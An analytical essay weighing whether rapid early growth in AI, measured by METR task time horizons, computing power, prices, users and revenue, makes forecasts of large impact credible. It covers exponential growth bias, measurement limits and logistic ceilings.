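# Does AI's Rapid Early Growth Make Forecasts of Its Impact Credible?

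## The argument from early growth and the objection from broken promises

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing programs, answering questions or reading medical scans. In recent years, the computing power used for these systems, the money companies earn from them and the length of the tasks they can complete have all grown very quickly. Many researchers, executives and investors take this early growth as a reason to expect that AI will soon change the economy and daily life a great deal. Critics point to earlier predictions of machines that didn't arrive on time and to promised investments that were never made in full, and they conclude that the field's promoters are no longer credible.

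Advocates cite measurements of AI's early growth, while critics cite past promises that were broken. Because these are different kinds of evidence, both sides could be right about their own, and much of the difficulty is working out what that would mean for the forecasts.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. Suppose a firm has 100 customers and the number doubles every year. It has 800 customers after three years and 102,400 after ten. A rival that also starts with 100 but adds 300 every year is ahead after three years, with 1,000, but has only 3,100 after ten. The first firm's doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is one year. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time T reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply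 the quantity by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line.

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, gives two rules for doing such sums mentally: something that grows by x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks, and ten doublings multiply a quantity about a thousandfold. The early part of the curve misleads people most. Exponential growth tends to look slower than other kinds of growth at first (Teichman and Zamir 2022, *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*), as it did for the firm with 800 customers. So a small effect today is weak evidence against a large one later.

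What is growing also matters. Capability is what an AI system can do under test conditions. Adoption is how many people and firms use such systems, and how much they use them. Impact is the change AI makes to output, jobs, science or daily life. If a system passed a law exam and law firms bought it, but their lawyers got through no more cases each month, capability and adoption would have risen without a rise in impact.

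### The growth argument

The growth argument is the inference from fast early growth in a field to a large future impact. Its defenders seldom lay it out step by step, but it comes to something like this:

- Premise 1: Some quantity that measures AI has doubled at a fairly steady pace for years.
- Premise 2: Nothing that anyone now knows of will stop the doubling soon.
- Premise 3: A few more doublings would carry the quantity to a level at which AI has large effects.
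- Conclusion: AI will probably have large effects within the time those doublings take.

Measurement can settle whether the past doubling happened. The claim that nothing will stop it is less certain, since people who know of no obstacle may not have looked very hard. The claim about a few more doublings relies on an unstated step from capability or adoption to impact, and an advocate could be right about the growth for years and still be wrong about that step. The argument is more modest than its critics sometimes allow, though, because it does not require the growth to continue forever.

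Julian Schrittwieser made this argument to a wide audience in a September 2025 blog essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He had worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and the trade outlet PPC Land reported that he was by then a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He was responding to claims that AI was a bubble and that progress had stalled. He thought many observers compared conversations with successive models, noticed little difference and missed gains that showed up in tests. He cited two sets of results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that the length of software tasks these systems complete half the time was doubling about every seven months and had passed two hours. OpenAI had compared models with experienced professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, using graders who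 did not know whose work they were judging, and the best models had come close to the professionals.

Schrittwieser extrapolated these trends to predict that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match experts across many industries before the end of that year, and that models would often beat experts on many tasks by 2027. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, which at seven months each would end in November 2026. Reaching eight hours by mid-2026 would therefore require a somewhat faster pace or a starting point some way above two hours. At the seven-month pace, ten doublings would turn two hours into about 2,000, roughly a person's working year, in a little under six years.

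Schrittwieser compared the mood of 2025 with the first weeks of Covid-19. Anyone who extrapolated could see what was coming, he wrote, yet "politicians, journalists and most public commentators kept treating it as a remote possibility". There is good evidence that people misjudged the growth in cases, even in hindsight. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate how many cases the country had had on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

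But the same epidemic shows how soon exponential growth can end. Lammers and colleagues report that American cases went from a few dozen to 200,000 during March 2020 and were doubling every three days. Eleven more doublings, which would take 33 days, would have infected more people than live in the United States. Extrapolating the trend was therefore informative for a week or two but gave an impossible number by May. Epidemiologists also knew the simple mechanism behind the growth. Each infected person infects several others, so new cases rise in proportion to existing ones until the virus runs short of people to infect. No one has an explanation of AI progress that is as simple or as well tested.

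### The overpromising objection

The overpromising objection is the claim that missed dates and undelivered resources discredit the forecasts of a field's promoters. In the same form as before:

- Premise 1: Promoters of AI have repeatedly named dates for achievements, and sums of money or computing power for projects, that then failed to appear. (Self-driving cars are the example most people reach for.)
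- Premise 2: The people who now forecast a large impact have the same interests as those earlier promoters. They want investors, customers, recruits and attention.
- Premise 3: A forecast from people with that record and those interests deserves less belief than the same forecast from someone without them.
- Conclusion: Anyone who hears the present forecasts should discount them.

It is fair to raise this objection against Schrittwieser's essay, because he works for a company that gains when people expect AI to matter a great deal. He may be entirely sincere, but the objection requires only that someone in his position would quite likely publish such an essay whether or not the forecast was sound. He praised OpenAI for integrity because it had released a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better than OpenAI's own model.

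But "discount" can mean two things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The strong form of the objection is that the forecast is probably false, while the weak form is only that the promoters' word is not evidence for or against it.

The weak form is much easier to defend. If a neighbour announces rain every morning, the announcement is no evidence for or against rain. To support the strong form, a critic could argue that the forecast is improbable even when the promoters' word is set aside, or that similar forecasts have been false so regularly that this one should be expected to fail too. Both are legitimate arguments, but the critic would still have to address the growth data.

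How much the weak form applies to those data depends on who collected them. If an outside evaluator measured the trend, a critic can ignore everything promoters say and still have to explain the trend. Figures from the companies themselves are more open to doubt. PPC Land noted that Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, models from xAI and Google, did worse in the evaluations Schrittwieser discussed than the scores in their release announcements had suggested. The overpromising objection therefore applies to some of the growth data as well as to promises, which is a good reason to prefer independent measurements.

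Exponential growth can also make an exaggerated claim true within a few years. Suppose a company claims that its systems handle tasks ten times as long as they really do. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of seven months the claim becomes true in just under two years. If the growth continues, a promoter could miss every date and still be roughly right about the decade, but if it stops first, the exaggerated claims never come true.

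### Why people underestimate exponential growth

Advocates also explain why so many people doubt them. Psychologists have found that people underestimate exponential growth, a tendency they call exponential growth bias, and Schrittwieser's title alludes to a similar idea. The research goes back to an experiment that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975. As Teichman and Zamir describe it, participants saw an index of air pollution for each year from 1970 to 1974, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some had to predict the 1979 value by intuition. Others had to say when the index would reach 25,000 if nobody did anything to stop it. Each value is around 2.7 times the one before, and the experimenters took 25,000 as the right answer for 1979. In some versions of the experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Drawing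 the series as a curve did not help, nor did asking participants to predict every year in turn.

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) fitted a model to this error. They found that people seem to understand that the series multiplies but apply a growth factor that is far too small, typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent. If a series grows by a factor of 2.7 at each step, people continue it as if the factor were about 1.2. Over five steps, the real series grows nearly 150-fold, and the imagined one less than threefold.

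Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls this famous experiment "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers still cite it more and more. Teichman and Zamir relay two of Hamann's criticisms: the numbers did not follow an exponential function exactly, and air pollution need not grow exponentially, so participants could reasonably make their own assumptions about what would happen next. They add, rightly it seems, that the evidence for the bias does not depend on this one study. Later experiments with other designs found it again, including among economics and business students who had taken relevant courses. In one of them, about a third of participants multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, ignoring compounding.

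How growth is described affects how badly people underestimate it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told some participants that cases of a disease grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer was about a million cases in both groups. The median guess was 15,000 among people given the growth rate and 256,000 among those given the doubling time, and the share who underestimated fell from 90% to 67%. People also made considerably smaller errors when the series was inverted so that it fell, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, although only about a quarter of those who worked from numbers continued it correctly. Advocates who quote doubling times are therefore using one of the clearer ways to present their case, but most listeners will probably still guess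 too low.

The bias also appears outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as a pervasive tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them intuitively. They found that households with more of the bias borrow more, save less and prefer loans and investments with shorter terms, even after controlling for many other household characteristics. Their earlier working paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, illustrates the mistake with a 1983 survey that asked Americans what they would pay in total for $1,000 of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, and then what interest rate those payments implied. The most common total was $1,200. Paying $200 in interest on $1,000 looks like a rate of 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the buyer pays off the debt over the course of the year. Fewer than 1% of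 respondents gave a rate that matched their own total, and over 99% of the errors were too low.

This is clearly a mistake with a loan, because the contract fixes the interest rate and the debt will compound whatever the borrower believes. No contract fixes the rate of AI progress. The experiments show that people misjudge where a curve leads if it continues, but they cannot show whether any particular curve will. A critic who expects AI progress to slow may have miscalculated, or may have calculated correctly but rejected the assumption that the curve continues. Rejecting it is often sensible. Schonger and Sele themselves note that most or all of the exponential processes they have in mind reach some limit, so a logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially and then levels off, may describe the long run better.

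The bias does not even consistently favour the advocates. In another experiment that Teichman and Zamir describe, participants watched duckweed spread exponentially over a simulated pond and predicted when it would cover the surface. Because they underestimated the growth, they overestimated how long the pond would take to fill. If AI is growing towards a limit, people who make the same mistake will underestimate how much it can do and expect its growth to last longer than it does.

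### What a chart leaves out

The critics' basic reply to the growth argument is that a chart shows what happened but doesn't explain it. The physicist David Deutsch argued in a TED talk that predicting a trend will continue, without saying what causes it, amounts to saying "a wizard did it".

Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. Three more years at that pace would bring it to $9 trillion, and another three to $2.7 quadrillion, some 24 times what the whole world now produces in a year. World output grows by three or four per cent a year, and the two trends cannot both continue. A forecaster has to judge which one will change, and the trends alone don't show that.

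An advocate might defend the revenue curve by saying that AI will transform the economy and make world output grow faster. That could be true, but the curve can no longer serve as evidence for it, because this defence already assumes that AI will be transformative.

This reply is strongest against long extrapolations, which careful advocates do not need. Two or three more doublings of a company's revenue, or of the length of task a model can finish, would not lead to an absurd result. If AI revenue came anywhere near what the world now pays for office and professional work, that would be strong evidence of a large impact, whatever happened to growth afterward. But even over a short stretch, the shape of the curve is open to dispute. Teichman and Zamir cite the legal scholar John Golden, who holds that technological progress usually follows a power law, in which the quantity grows as a fixed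 power of the time elapsed. Such growth also speeds up and can look exponential for a while, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

So an advocate who claims that nothing will stop the growth soon needs more support than the lack of a known obstacle. The advocate has to explain what has driven the growth, whether more chips, more spending or better methods, and how much longer each of these can continue. The answer may differ for computing power, revenue and test results.

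## What is growing in AI and how it is measured

The growth argument usually starts from test results, and its defenders most often cite METR's time horizons, which Schrittwieser extrapolated in his essay. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's work, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The hours measure how hard the task is, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

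METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier faults can understand. So a horizon of 2,000 hours would mean more than being able to do a year's worth of small jobs.

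### From human working times to a trend line

METR's January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of one times four. A very slow attempt therefore affects the result less than it would in an ordinary average.

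METR next runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and wrote the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. This is called a logistic regression, but it has no bearing on whether AI progress over the years follows a logistic curve. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

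The same curve gives a horizon for any other probability of success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, the 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons. That implies a β of about 0.6, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success nearly in half. A system with a two-hour 50% horizon would then complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

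These percentages mostly reflect differences between tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore not much help in predicting which two-hour tasks the model can do reliably.

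Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth. METR also tried a straight line without the logarithm and a hyperbola, which eventually rises faster than any exponential, but both fitted the models released up to March 2025 much less well. METR rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no slowdown yet.

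### How fast the horizon has doubled

The seven-month doubling time that Schrittwieser cited came from Kwa and colleagues and covered models from 2019 to 2025. For the January 2026 version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times for the old and new tasks:

| Models in the trend | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
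|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the revision, because METR did not run the oldest models on the new tasks and kept their earlier estimates. The other rows, all based on METR's data, imply very different growth. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, 131 days (about 4.3 months) by seven, and 89 days by 17. Starting from two hours, two years of growth would give a horizon of about 26 hours at the slowest rate, 95 hours at the middle one and nearly 600 at the fastest. In working time, that ranges from a few days to more than three months.

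Much of the change between the two columns came from the tasks. The revised set lowered the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. The measured growth in the horizon between the same two models was therefore 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap a good deal, at 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 on the new. But this agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the two versions share 155 tasks and so are not independent replications, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes.

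The comparison down each column is better evidence that growth has sped up, since both sets of tasks give shorter doubling times for recent models. But estimates over short periods are noisy. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's original tasks gave 109 days for 2024 and 2025 together when models from later in 2025 were included. Only 11 of the models in the revised version were the best available when they came out, so one or two strong releases can move a recent trend considerably. It seems safe to say that the horizon's doubling time has been well under seven months since 2023, but whether it is nearer three months or five is much less certain.

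In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

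### How far to trust the horizons

The measurements are least reliable for the best models. Of the 228 tasks in the January version, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the other 26. Once a model completes nearly every task, the test also gives little indication of how much more it can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

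Even where METR has timed people, the times could be too short or too long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that METR leaves out failed attempts, which biases task lengths downwards. If four engineers try a hard task and only the quickest finishes, the recorded length is that one person's time. But the people METR hires lack the background a regular employee would bring to each task. Someone who already knew the program might do in half an hour what takes a newcomer two hours, so METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job.

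*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested how much such errors matter to the growth argument by treating the human times as uncertain and carrying that uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

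If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every model's time horizon also doubles, and the line on the chart moves up without becoming steeper. An error by a factor of 2.3 equals about 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it would change the date on which a model reaches a given horizon by about five months. Such an error seriously distorts an estimate of what a model can do today but has little effect on a forecast of the next decade.

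An error that grows with task length would distort the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it had, the recorded times would be too short, especially for the hardest tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. METR could settle this by releasing more data about which engineers attempted which tasks.

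#### Equal multiples and equal steps

Each doubling in task length may not represent the same amount of progress, even though doublings are equal steps on a logarithmic chart. On such a chart, the step from three minutes to 30 is as large as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether such steps represent equal progress by estimating each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI systems succeeded at it, then comparing that difficulty with the time the task takes humans. They used a flexible curve for this comparison, where METR had assumed a straight line.

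Difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was not much harder for an AI system than one that takes three. A small improvement could therefore multiply a model's horizon several times in this region, while the same multiple at longer horizons would require a much larger improvement. The flexible curve also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fit. It changed the estimated horizons most for models of GPT-4's generation, which had horizons between two and 15 minutes, and moved some estimates outside METR's published confidence intervals.

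Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their model also gives each system an ability score that does not depend on hours. To compare these with METR's published horizons, they had to rescale the scores and put them in an exponent, and the results matched almost exactly. Ability itself has risen by roughly similar amounts in equal periods, and the growth is exponential only when ability is converted into human working time.

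An advocate can fairly answer that working time is what matters, since employers pay for hours rather than abstract ability. Even so, the conversion has been measured only on tasks that take people up to about 30 hours, the longest now available, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle for it to stay the same for longer tasks. If the curve is flat again somewhere between a week and a year, horizons will rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If it is steep there, horizons will stall even as the models improve.

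#### What the tasks leave out

METR also reports that 80% horizons have followed nearly the same trend as 50% horizons, but this is only weak additional evidence for the trend. Two parameters, α and β, determine each model's entire curve, so the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations. A better result on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the fitted curve.

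Companies could also train for the test. The blogger shash42 observed in *How to game the METR plot* that the original version had just 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, an important range, and that published descriptions show what such tasks involve. Most are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems. A developer could make or buy similar practice material and raise its model's horizon by more than the model's general ability. This is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that any company deliberately trained for the test. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their models' programming anyway.

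The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR scores them for "messiness" on 16 features, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives their average score as 3.2, with none above eight. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so a figure for software cannot simply be applied to law or medicine. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work inside AI companies are far shorter than those measured in the tests.

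The time horizon is good evidence that one kind of capability has grown exponentially for several years. It is decent evidence of the recent rate and rather poor evidence of how long a task the newest model can do.

### Chips and prices

Computing power is easier to define than ability, because engineers can count a chip's operations per second without choosing which tasks to test. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth is still exponential, but its doubling time has lengthened from under five months to nine.

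Growth in chip sales has slowed, but each quarter's sales still add more computing power than the last, and companies can keep using chips they bought in earlier years. Epoch AI counted all the chips sold to date and estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, 2026). Capacity grew faster than sales largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents, and Epoch AI expects capacity growth to slow. An advocate and a critic could each cite a different one of these figures and accurately call it the growth of AI computing.

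Prices have changed even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the cost had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That 750-fold fall is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

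This series tracks the price of a fixed level of performance, which is the right way to compare like with like. But a customer who always uses the newest model may not see their bill fall. For the growth argument, the more important effect of falling prices is that work that was possible but too expensive last year can become worth doing this year, even if the best models don't improve.

### Users and revenue

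Most adoption figures come from the AI companies themselves, which have an interest in reporting large numbers. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion users across all its products in September 2026. In October 2026, PPC Land reported Alphabet's figure of more than a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, up from 650 million a year earlier.

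The two companies can't be ranked by these numbers, because one counts monthly users and the other counts weekly users. Someone who opens an app once a month is a monthly user but, in most weeks, not a weekly one. Both figures also count a person who asks for one recipe the same as a programmer who runs several agents all day. User numbers can't keep doubling for long, since three more doublings of OpenAI's total would exceed the world's population. If use keeps growing exponentially for long, it will have to be because each person uses AI more on average, which user counts measure poorly.

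Revenue captures heavier use better, because heavy users generally pay more. The usual figure is annualised revenue, which is more current than an annual total but less certain, because it includes money the company has not yet earned.

In September 2026 several outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios then reported that this figure included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). By the end of November, annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). OpenAI maintains that it is growing rapidly.

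The difference comes from accounting. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use OpenAI's models, and the cloud company keeps $20 and passes on $80 (an invented split). OpenAI reports $100 of revenue under gross accounting and $80 under net accounting, though it receives $80 either way. Either method can give a fair picture of growth if a company uses it consistently, but a chart that switches from net to gross shows a jump caused only by the change in method.

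Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so its totals are not directly comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion. This method can't explain Anthropic's 300-fold rise in three years, however, unless the method changed during that time. The disputed $20 billion matters less to the growth argument than the headlines suggested. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year before, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that pace, a company grows from $50 billion to $70 billion in under four months. The two flat months are a bigger problem for the growth argument. They are too short a period to show that the trend has ended, but steady exponential growth would have added about a fifth.

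### What drives the growth

Since 2023 the time horizon has grown about sevenfold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold. The two have no common unit, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much methods have improved. Besides adding chips, AI companies also have researchers who find ways to get more from the same computing power, and AI systems now do some of that research.

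METR investigated this at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave it access to staff for interviews and to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to three times as fast. At those rates, progress that used to take Anthropic a year would take between four and about nine months.

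The main public evidence comes from an internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The index can draw on many more kinds of test than a measure in hours can, but like the ability scores in Nguyen and Fithian's model, it has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, and it is hard to say how much improvement a point represents.

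This interpretation also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz, who finds the report convincing, concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation no longer fits once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose the removal, and it stated that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. An outside evaluator's conclusion is still worth more than a press release, but a critic who doubts it cannot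 check the work and has to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of it but cited no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what this explanation would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence.

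AI progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so that research output rises with the square root of each. With experimental computing power fixed, four times the labour doubles output and nine times the labour triples it. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so doubling the pace of progress today would require perhaps ten times the labour.

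Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to the estimate, which Cotra calls very uncertain. The agreement is weak evidence, because a different assumption about how much experiments matter would change the estimate considerably, and people are not very good at judging how much a tool has sped up their own work.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks AI labour has contributed a good deal to the faster progress, but attributes some of it to easier gains from reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding successful attempts. The two causes have different implications for the second premise of the growth argument, that nothing will stop the doubling soon. If AI labour drives most of the acceleration, each better model speeds up work on the next, and future doublings may be faster than past ones. If the acceleration comes instead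 from early gains in reinforcement learning, progress could slow again once companies have used those up.

Davidson takes the doubled pace as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments must hold back research. But the shortage could still appear later, because testing the ideas produced by ten times as much labour would take more computing power, and the supply of new chips is growing more slowly than in 2023.

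## How far a growth curve can be extrapolated

The growth argument depends on the assumption that the doubling will not stop soon, and advocates often cite the curve itself as evidence. They reason that growth would already have slowed if AI were close to a limit, and METR has seen no slowdown in the time horizon. Critics correctly reply that growth towards a limit looks exponential until the limit is near. For the same reason, it is very hard for them to say where the limit is, and researchers who tried with METR's data put it far too low.

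### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The usual description of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve:

S(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here S(t) is the quantity at time t, and M is the ceiling it approaches. The parameter α sets the speed of early growth, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when the curve stops steepening. At t₀ the exponential term equals one, so the quantity is half its ceiling.

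Long before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than one, and the formula is almost the same as

S(t) ≈ M e^(−αt₀) × e^(αt)

The early part of a logistic curve is approximately exponential. The ceiling M and the inflection date t₀ affect it only through the product M e^(−αt₀), where α is the growth rate. Early data can therefore determine α and that product, but not M and t₀ separately, because a high ceiling with a late inflection point can give the same product as a low ceiling with an early one.

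Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and double each period at first, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000:

| Periods elapsed | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 100 | 7,662 | 32,768 |

After three periods the two curves differ by about 7%, so measurements accurate to 10% could not distinguish them. After ten periods they differ tenfold. METR's estimates of individual models' time horizons can be off by a factor of about two in either direction. With that much error, a single measurement could not separate the curves until the lower one reached its inflection point, between the sixth and seventh periods.

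The growth rate of a logistic curve falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A quantity at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate, a difference few people would notice in noisy data. So the lack of a slowdown in METR's chart is good evidence against a ceiling just above current horizons, but almost no evidence against a ceiling ten times higher than current horizons. At one doubling every 131 days, tenfold growth takes about 14 months.

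The timing of the slowdown offers an advocate some reassurance. Each doubling of the ceiling delays the inflection point by about one doubling time, so raising the ceiling from 100 to 10,000 delays it by fewer than seven doubling times. If the doubling time is a few months, a forecaster who overestimates the ceiling a hundredfold is therefore wrong about the date of the slowdown by only a few years.

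METR does not fit a logistic curve, partly because when data cover only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

#### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who specialises in S-curves, and Alain Debecker used simulations to find out how much data would be enough. They fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data, varying the length of the record and the size of the measurement errors. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, gives a rule of thumb from the results. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. (An essay that Modis published in 2007 gives the confidence as 95%.)

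This rule is encouraging for someone studying a market that is already half full. It helps much less with AI, because METR's errors are far larger than 10% and nobody knows whether the data cover half the curve. A forecaster can judge that only from the fitted ceiling, which is itself in doubt. The simulated data also came from logistic curves, so the rule does not allow for a real process with some other shape.

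Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, also warns that fitted ceilings tend to be too low. After fitting between 15,000 and 20,000 curves over 22 years, Modis had found this bias in every fitting program. The curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make the bias worse. The table above suggests a reason. Raising a ceiling that is already far above the data hardly changes the part of the curve that the data cover, so high ceilings all fit about equally well, but a chance dip in the last few points can lower the ceiling a lot.

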